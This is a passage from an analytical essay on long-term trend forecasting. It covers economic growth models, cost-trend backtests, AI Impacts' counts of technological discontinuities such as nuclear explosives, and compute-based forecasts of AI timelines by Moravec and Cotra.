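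Robin Hanson used DeLong's series, with newer estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, but did not look for a single accelerating curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. To join an old mode x to a new mode y, he combined them as

output = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

The larger p is, the more sudden the change. In the best fit to his 54 data points, p was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

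| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a further mode brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson's date for this change depends on what he assumes is constant across modes. If each mode enlarges the economy by the same amount, the change should have come in 1976 or 1996. If each mode doubles the same number of times while it dominates, the change comes in 2067 or 2075. A comparison with the growth of animal brains gives 2120.

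Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so it should fit better. A backtest is more informative. With data only up to 1900, a simpler version of the model, a sum of four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, against an actual 37-fold. The version Hanson preferred predicted only 22-fold.

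The preferred version has since erred in the other direction, as its parameters imply that output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, when it actually doubled. The forecast for the next mode was also unstable. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an email announcing an early draft, gave that mode's doubling time as between one month and four years. Two or three transitions are too few to show what a typical transition looks like.

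### Roodman's random paths

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single curve but allowed for accidents such as plagues and wars. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is world output, s and δ are constants and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. With B at zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. Anything above zero gives acceleration and, without the shocks, infinity at a finite date. Roodman fitted the equation to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent.

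The shocks come at every instant, and each affects everything after it. Roodman borrowed this technique from the pricing of stock options. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language companion, plots twenty simulated histories that start from the same point. One takes off by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, output in the median one reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years.

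Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse, not that output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

He also checked where the model fails. Fitted to data up to 1700, it gave only a 5 per cent chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of its simulations, while all four readings since 1990 were low. If the model were accurate, the high and low results would be scattered at random. The pattern suggests that growth in the nineteenth century departed from the earlier trend and that recent growth has been slower than the long trend implies. The recent gap is widening, and a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 9 per cent a year by 2026, roughly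 three times the actual rate.

### What happened around 1960

In Slate Star Codex's *1960*, Scott Alexander plots the time the world economy took to double and finds that it shrank for thousands of years, then stopped shrinking around 1960. He writes that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian could each have extended the line and arrived at the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives less consistent dates for when growth would become infinite. Extrapolating from growth between 0 and 500 CE gives a date somewhere between 1700 and 2000, from 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, and from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century.

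Alexander's explanation is that people have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history more output meant more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke when parents began to have fewer children than they could afford. Machines such as tractors replaced much human labour, but they cannot invent anything. He suggests that AI could restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers directly.

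Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives much the same explanation but dates the break to about 1880. That date refers to income per person in the richest countries, which has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years with no sign of acceleration. The other date refers to world output, which probably kept accelerating until the middle of the twentieth century because more countries were industrialising.

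One difficulty for this account is that growth in income per person in the United States hardly changed while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Davidson argues that the number of researchers kept growing exponentially because a rising share of people went into research, and that this roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, steady growth is temporary, because the share of people in research cannot rise for ever.

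Roodman thinks that acceleration, which economists treat as a puzzle, is the normal result when more output leads to more of everything that produces it, including technology. In his example, an economy doubles its labour, capital, skills and technology, so output rises fourfold. With four times as much to invest, it then triples each of them, and output rises another ninefold. Standard models produce steady growth only because their builders assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. On this view, the last two centuries could be a pause in the acceleration.

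Charles Jones instead emphasises weak links. Production depends on many steps, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), desktop computers have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at 2 per cent a year. Weak links explain why rapid progress in one technology need not raise overall economic growth, but they don't explain why growth accelerated in the past.

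*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, does not grow exponentially but rises by a roughly constant amount each year. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A statistical comparison in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also favours straight-line growth. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by the time it reaches 200, so a gradual slowdown in percentage terms needs no special cause.

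The demographic account has the most support for population itself, where the fall in births is well documented. For output the question is still open, partly because a jump to a faster mode and a smooth acceleration are hard to tell apart in such rough data. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the difference matters less than it seems, since either pattern leaves room for another acceleration this century. He is right that either pattern allows one, but the predicted dates depend entirely on the choice of curve.

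### Changing the past to test the curve

Stuart Armstrong's 2012 essay *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* proposes a way to judge such models without waiting for the future. A trend model uses a few past events and ignores everything else. If the ignored things don't matter, changing them should not make the forecast wrong. The test is to imagine a change that alters the model's inputs, and so its forecast, but not the real outcome, or one that alters the outcome but not the inputs. If either change is plausible given what we know about the world, the model is fragile.

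Hanson's model depends on when farming and industry began and how fast each grew. Armstrong imagines histories in which a bad climate kept people hunting for far longer, people had more nutritious crops and hundreds of species to domesticate, or ancient Greece had an industrial revolution. Each change would move the forecast for the next growth mode, which Hanson expected to come from copying human brains in computers or from AI. But none of them would make a brain easier or harder to copy. Conversely, if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be so easy to preserve and scan that brain copying arrived in the 1960s. Hanson's model would then give the wrong forecast, because its inputs would not have changed.

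Kurzweil's milestone chart is no better. It covers a past full of mass extinctions, so Armstrong thinks it fair to imagine one more, such as the Toba supervolcano killing every human. Writing and computers would then never have been invented, and the Singularity that Kurzweil predicts for 2045 would not happen.

Moore's law holds up much better when Armstrong imagines different circumstances. He supposes that Intel went bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody discovered the printing method used to make chips. He doesn't think any of these would clearly have ended the trend.

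Readers objected that Armstrong had treated Moore's law more leniently, since an asteroid in 1985 would have stopped that too. He replied that he changed only the kinds of event that each model is meant to cover, and Moore's law is not meant to cover asteroids. A more serious objection is that an event can be easy to imagine and still be very unlikely. History may be less accidental than it looks. For example, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, probably because the last ice age had ended.

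Armstrong also judges Moore's law too generously, because we know more about its causes than he acknowledged. Its pace depended on ever more researchers, so the trend could continue without a particular company or material, but not if research budgets stopped growing.

The test undermines dates the most. If farming had begun 5,000 years later, Hanson's forecast date for the next mode would change, but farming would still have grown hundreds of times as fast as hunting. In Roodman's simulations, random shocks also shift the take-off by thousands of years without removing the tendency to accelerate, but that tendency remains because he built it into the equation.

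### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They think science cannot settle three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far back a forecaster should look, and whether technology will accelerate, advance steadily or stagnate. Anyone who expects a transformation has to take a position on all three.

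They are right about the most general form of Kurzweil's law, because any slowdown can count as the end of one S-curve and the law doesn't specify when the next must begin. Kurzweil and Modis could accept all the same data and still disagree about the ceiling.

The claim is too strong for models that make definite forecasts. Census figures refuted von Foerster's population hyperbola, and surveys of internet users refuted Modis's forecast of 72 per cent. Roodman's tests count against Alexander's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution was part of a smooth curve. If world output is still growing at 3 per cent a year in the 2040s, Roodman's curve will have failed as clearly as von Foerster's did.

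The choice of how far back to look can rest partly on evidence. Davidson gives more weight to the last 150 years when forecasting the near future, because the data are better, and more to the last 10,000 years when looking further ahead. The long record deserves somewhat less weight than its length suggests, because much of it rests on the same few population estimates.

Believing a forecast can also change the outcome. Fisher and Severini warn that if governments and companies become convinced that human-level AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first and may make the forecast come true, much as the chip industry did when it adopted Moore's law as a schedule.

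## How often do long trends hold, and how often do they break?

Adams, Corthell and von Foerster made unusually bold forecasts, so their errors are weak evidence of how well an ordinary trend model performs. To find a success rate, researchers have to apply one forecasting rule to many technologies and measure the errors. Groups at the Santa Fe Institute and Oxford did this with records of product costs. AI Impacts instead searched history for sudden jumps, where extrapolating a trend fails worst.

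### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered prices and production figures for 62 products, including transistors, solar panels, beer, aluminium and many industrial chemicals, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. This measure is crude for products like transistors, whose quality has changed greatly, but it allows comparisons between very different products.

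They compared six formulas. The oldest is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 in a paper on the cost of aeroplanes. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Each doubling of total production then cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. The generalised form of Moore's law makes cost depend only on time:

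cost = B × e^(−rt)

Under this formula, progress continues at the rate r regardless of how much anyone produces or spends. Goddard's law uses each year's production instead of the running total, on the theory that cost falls because of economies of scale. The remaining formulas were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Goddard's.

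Nagy and colleagues backtested each formula from many starting years. They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual cost, so a forecast of twice the actual cost counted the same as a forecast of half of it.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's law was worse over short periods, and Moore's was slightly worse over long ones. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws, so a forecaster gains little from choosing one law over another.

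Moore's law and Wright's law forecast nearly equally well because production, like cost, usually changes exponentially. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10 per cent a year while its total production doubles every three years. Moore's law describes this as a fall of 10 per cent a year and Wright's law as a fall of 27 per cent per doubling, but their forecasts are identical. The forecasts differ only if production starts to grow at a different rate. If it began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict that cost would fall by 15 per cent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10. The database had too few such cases to show which law is right. The answer matters to a government deciding whether subsidies for production would make a technology cheaper. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds only a slight advantage for Wright's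 law. The two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Nagy and colleagues also dispute Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has "spoiled and deeply confused" everyone. In their data, beer and chemicals improved along the same kind of curve as computer hardware, but more slowly. This qualifies Smil's objection but doesn't refute it, because his complaint was about the speed.

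Forecast errors grew at an increasing rate as the forecasts reached further ahead. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of more than a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

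### Why errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. The usual way to fit Moore's law treats each year's departure from the line as temporary, so that an unusually bad year has no effect on the next. They assumed instead that the departures last. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

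where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and the shock is a random number with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A shortage that raises the price this year moves the starting point for every later year.

The forecaster estimates the drift from m years of past changes and extends it h years ahead from the latest cost. Two things can go wrong. First, h new shocks will occur, each with variance K², and together they contribute hK². Second, the estimated drift is an average over m past shocks, so it has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Adding the two gives

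variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The table applies this to a ten-year forecast. For K it uses 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's figure for solar modules.

| | 5 years of data | 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| New shocks, h | 10 | 10 |
| Error in the drift, h²/m | 20 | 2.5 |
| Total | 30 | 12.5 |
| Typical error in the cost | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 95% range around the forecast | factor of 5.0 either way | factor of 2.8 either way |

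Eight times as much data cuts the variance by more than half, but no amount of data could bring it below 10, because past data contain no information about future shocks. Future shocks and error in the estimated slope contribute equally when the forecast horizon, h, equals the length of the record, m. If a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, most of its expected error therefore comes from the slope estimate.

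Solar modules had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year. At that rate, their price would fall to 37 per cent of its starting level in a decade. Based on the error ranges in the table, the chance that they would be no cheaper after ten years is about 11 per cent if the forecaster has five years of data and 3 per cent if the forecaster has forty years.

These figures somewhat understate the uncertainty because they assume K is known, when a forecaster has to estimate it from the same record. Having to estimate K multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years of data and 1.05 for forty. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and allowing for that roughly doubles the variance again.

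Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only five yearly changes in cost. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, and the spread of errors also matched once they allowed for runs of good and bad years. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which suggests the trends were fairly stable. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, with K rising by about three-quarters of a percentage point for each extra percentage point of yearly improvement.

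Their own forecast for solar modules started from a price of 82 cents a watt in 2013 and gave a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than that. For 2024, the method gives a central forecast of 27 cents and a 95 per cent range from about 6 cents to $1.24. The actual price in 2024 was about 10 cents, near the bottom of that range.

### Do forecasts err in one direction?

Tsai and colleagues describe a test on six energy technologies in which both expert judgments and formulas such as Wright's law predicted slower falls in cost than happened. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of more than eleven years predicted slightly faster falls than happened, though they had less data for these. The direction of the error seems to depend on which technologies and years a study covers. Tsai and colleagues also report that a Moore's law forecast based on transistor counts up to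 2014 gave ranges that contained every count from then until 2018, though four years is a short test.

*A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis by Wagenvoort (2026), finds that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve consistently put the ceiling too low. The bias can persist even after a technology has completed 30 per cent of its growth, and the estimates vary widely. This fits Sandberg's warning that early data make the inflection point appear close to the present. A forecaster who switches from an exponential to an S-curve to be cautious may therefore replace an overestimate of growth with an underestimate.

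Wagenvoort's correction uses simulation. The forecaster fits a curve, generates many artificial histories with the same growth rate and noise, fits a curve to each, and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall below the true ones. The forecaster can then raise the original estimate accordingly. This works because estimates of the growth rate and noise, unlike estimates of the ceiling, are nearly unbiased.

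The thesis also compiles 120 histories of technologies spreading, and finds that growth before and after the midpoint is not symmetrical, although the logistic curve assumes it is. A forecasting method based on these histories gave well-calibrated ranges, meaning that outcomes fell inside them about as often as they should, but the ranges are extremely wide. The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the 90 per cent range runs from 13 trillion to 470 trillion.

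### Which technologies have records?

All these tests rely on technologies that somebody thought worth recording. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of price and production data in the same unit, so a product abandoned after five years could not appear. One step in Wagenvoort's data cleaning requires a complete S-curve, which excludes technologies that collapsed early.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, maize, refined sugar and American nuclear power. Nuclear power became about 14 per cent more expensive each year in their data, and for several decades experts had forecast nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three. Dropping such cases makes sense in a study of improving technologies, and the error formula would work equally well for a technology that was getting worse.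 But Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using each one's whole record, including the later years on which they then tested their forecasts. A forecaster at the time could not have seen those years, and a technology that improved for a while and then stopped was more likely to be dropped.

Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals. Timing may also matter, because many of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the raw materials for plastics and many other chemicals. The backtests are good evidence that a cost trend that has held for ten or twenty years will probably continue for another five or ten. They cover too short a period to be evidence about fifty-year forecasts, and Nagy and colleagues think Moore's law may do much worse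 than Wright's over long periods.

### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts selected its cases with the opposite bias. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, from sources that included a public bounty and a Google Images search for steep graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports on 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size.

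As with the ships, the researchers measured each new record by how many years early it came:

years early = (progress since the last record ÷ previous progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, so it came 95 years early. For exponential trends, the researchers made the same calculation using growth rates. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if, judging by eye, they thought the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

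The researchers found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of the large ones were robust, and ten events caused all 14. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. Because the researchers looked for trends with jumps, they treat 32 per cent as a rough upper limit for technology in general. Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4 per cent of new records but 14 per cent of all progress, so a forecaster who ignores them will usually be right but will occasionally miss a lot of progress.

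The kind of measure mattered a lot:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years | Jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Total books produced | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Features that are useful but not the main purpose of a product jumped most often. Measures closer to what people wanted were much smoother, although six trends are too few for a firm conclusion. This helps reconcile the investigation with the backtests, which used cost. Many people are always trying to lower the cost of a product, and they usually find many small ways to do it, but a record for size or height can stand for decades until someone has a reason to beat it.

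### What caused the large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Four of the ten come from three closely related records for crossing the Atlantic, so the list provides fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

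Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range from 1903, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one had enough range to cross it. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

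Missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. That speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. A forecaster watching only the record holders would have missed this jump, but Grace points out that someone who had plotted rocket speeds separately could have predicted it.

Other jumps came from demand or ambition. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile. The Germans built it mainly to frighten Parisians, and it was neither accurate nor very destructive. As with the Great Eastern, engineers could perhaps have built it earlier if anyone had wanted it.

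New physics accounts for two of the events. Theorists had thought superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in very cold materials, was impossible at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the next year a related material did so at more than 90 degrees. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

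Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees progress jump above its trend should expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

### The case of nuclear explosives

Explosives are the standard example of a trend that broke. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best value rose from around 0.5 to around 2. In 1945, the Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500.

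The rise from 0.5 to 2 took a thousand years, or 500 years per doubling. At that rate, the jump from 2 to 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings, would have taken another 5,600 years. AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000 years, and its other ways of drawing the trend all give more than 3,000. No reasonable choice of curve removes this jump, although a hyperbola did remove the jumps in ship size.

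A different measure does remove it. The table gives the cost of an explosion equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

By this measure the first nuclear weapons were no improvement, though the evidence is thin. The figure for the cost of making one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot, asked before take-off what his bomb had cost, guessed $25 million. The figures for ordinary explosives cover only the explosive, not the bomb casing or other parts. But the costs would have to be wrong by a very large factor for there to have been a jump like the one in energy per kilogram.

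Neither measure is quite what a general cared about. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that a nuclear bomb needs one aeroplane, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs needs many aeroplanes and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen more suddenly than the cost of an explosion. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that, including development, the nuclear bombs of the Second World War cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that by 1950 they cost about a tenth as much. On that estimate the change took around five years, which is very fast but not instantaneous. Some readers replied that the slow bombers of the time might not have reached Soviet cities, so the strategic advantage could have taken longer to arrive.

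The jump happened mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and there is no usable source of energy in between. People often attribute it to critical mass, the minimum amount of nuclear fuel that can sustain a chain reaction, but *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argues that critical mass explains very little of it. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, so even if they could have built steadily stronger bombs from then until 1945, they would still have made as much progress in seven years as the old rate would have produced in thousands.

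The case also shows a limit of one general argument for smooth progress, which applies only to inventions that people already know are possible. According to the argument, if projects become gradually cheaper, people will start each one as soon as it is worth doing, so nothing should suddenly become a bargain. The high cost of the first bombs seems to fit, but Grace rejects this explanation because nobody had considered a nuclear bomb and turned it down as too expensive. Governments spent enormous sums almost as soon as physicists told them that it might work.

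### Patterns, and the choice of measure

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, draws four tentative lessons from the AI Impacts cases. The first version of a technology nearly always has little practical use. For example, the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save its first patient. Progress speeds up after that first version. The intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but every six months for more than fifteen years after the first laser in 1960. Less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Experts disagree about which approach will work until one succeeds.

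Korzekwa thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong, and admits that the sample favours technologies that arrived in distinct steps. Moore's law is an exception to the second pattern, because computing kept improving smoothly through several changes of hardware. The third pattern may simply reflect the fact that almost everything was accelerating between 1700 and 1950.

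Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the first pattern. Korzekwa argues that nuclear fuel was so scarce and the war so urgent that the designers had to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. In the online discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader argued that the physics alone was enough, because the Hiroshima bomb was crude and inefficient yet still far surpassed every ordinary bomb. Korzekwa answered that lasers had at least as great a physical advantage over other lights, yet the first laser was not very useful, because its inventor could build it cheaply and improve it later. That supports his explanation for lasers, but it is hard to imagine a working nuclear bomb being as ineffective as the first laser.

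The same reader objected more broadly that anyone who can choose the measure and the period can make any history look smooth or sudden, so the claim that progress was smooth by some measure is always true and therefore worthless. The first transatlantic telegraph, which took 16 hours to send 98 words, supports this objection. AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

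Korzekwa replied that the patterns describe what usually happens and are not laws. That is a fair defence of the patterns, but it doesn't answer the objection about measures. Fixing the measure before looking at the results answers it better. Nagy and colleagues did this by using unit cost for every product, so the objection doesn't undermine their finding that cost trends are fairly predictable. AI Impacts often chose its measures because they looked likely to contain jumps, so its count of 88 depends heavily on those choices. The bomb's jump in energy per kilogram is real, but it matters only when the explosive's weight is important and not just its cost.

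The reader advised studying physical limits instead of trend lines. Measurements of atomic masses in the early twentieth century showed how much energy a nucleus could release, which no chart of explosives could have shown. A forecaster in 1930 could have used them to estimate roughly how powerful a nuclear bomb could be, but not when to expect one, because nobody yet knew of a reaction that could release the energy.

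## Does a rising curve tell us when machines will match people?

Computing power has risen fairly steadily for a long time, but nobody knows how much of it a machine needs to do what people do. To predict a date from that curve, AI forecasters need a separate estimate of the threshold, and most have based theirs on the human brain.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when he was working on robot vision and his computer was far too slow for it. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that most AI researchers did not think speed was the obstacle. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

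Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, because neuroscientists know roughly what it computes. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he credits it with detecting edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second for the retina

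10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain

Moravec's figure for the retina comes from comparing it with a program that does much the same job. His figure for the whole brain assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. He could not check this assumption, because no program did what the rest of the brain does.

His estimates and dates changed over the years:

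| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built with an Apollo-sized budget | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories received | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

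Between the last two estimates the threshold rose tenfold and the machine became ten times cheaper, yet the date hardly moved, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. Exponential growth makes dates of this kind surprisingly insensitive to errors in the threshold:

shift in the date = doubling time × log₂(error in the threshold)

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec calculated that a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would move the arrival of intelligent machines by only 20 years. A thousandfold is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that computing power doubles every two years. His calculation doesn't limit the error in the forecast if the machines lacked something other than computing power.

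Moravec (1998) argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI systems tend to improve as fast as researchers' computers do. Robots began to drive long distances at speed, for example, once their computers became about a hundred times faster in the 1990s. He also allowed time for programmers to catch up with the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after cheap computers reached his threshold for matching the brain.

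### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a much more elaborate forecast of the same kind, titled "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors" (AXRP's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021). Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and an anchor is a threshold taken from biology.

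Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level program. Cotra estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, would have taken decades or centuries to train on the kind of computer that could run it.

Scott Alexander explains Cotra's method in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computing power at between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. A middle value of 10^15 corresponds to about 10^15 connections between neurons, each performing about one operation per second. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so it would need 10^16 operations per second. At ten operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that training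 adjusts), the model would have 10^15 parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3.

Results from earlier models suggested that training one of this size would take at least 10^30 operations. The total depends on what Cotra called the horizon, which is how long the system must wait to find out whether it acted well. (This is different from METR's time horizon.) A slot machine player learns the result in a second, but the founder of a company may have to wait ten years. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, with each step up multiplying the training compute by about a thousand.

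She added three anchors that do not depend on the size of a brain-like network. One counts the operations that a single brain performs while growing up. Another counts those of all animals since neurons evolved:

10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals × 10^5 operations per second = 10^41

This treats every animal as a nematode worm, since nematodes are so numerous that other animals barely affect the total. The last anchor treats the human genome as a model with 750 million parameters.

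In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the operations needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then to double every two years. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, the three trends add up to

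1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year

The last column of the table shows when each anchor would become affordable if these rates stayed constant.

| Anchor | Operations to train | Cotra's weight | Affordable at constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human childhood | 10^24 | 5% | before 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% | 2032 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% | 2040 |
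| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2060 |

The weights add up to 90 per cent because Cotra left 10 per cent for the possibility that no realistic amount of computing would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Her own model was more cautious than this simple calculation, partly because it limited spending to 1 per cent of GDP and gave each threshold a wide range. It put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

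Alexander noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although their thresholds differed by up to seventeen orders of magnitude. He wondered whether this agreement was reassuring or suspicious. Much of the agreement comes from the arithmetic. At 1.3 doublings a year, a thousandfold change in the threshold moves the date by less than eight years, so very different thresholds will give similar dates even if all of them are wrong. When Alexander replaced several of Cotra's weights and growth rates with ones he preferred, the median moved only to about 2065.

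### A ship as big as the moon

To show how such a forecast could go wrong, Alexander imagined a scientist in 1858 who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that a ship will be able to do so when it is as big as the moon.

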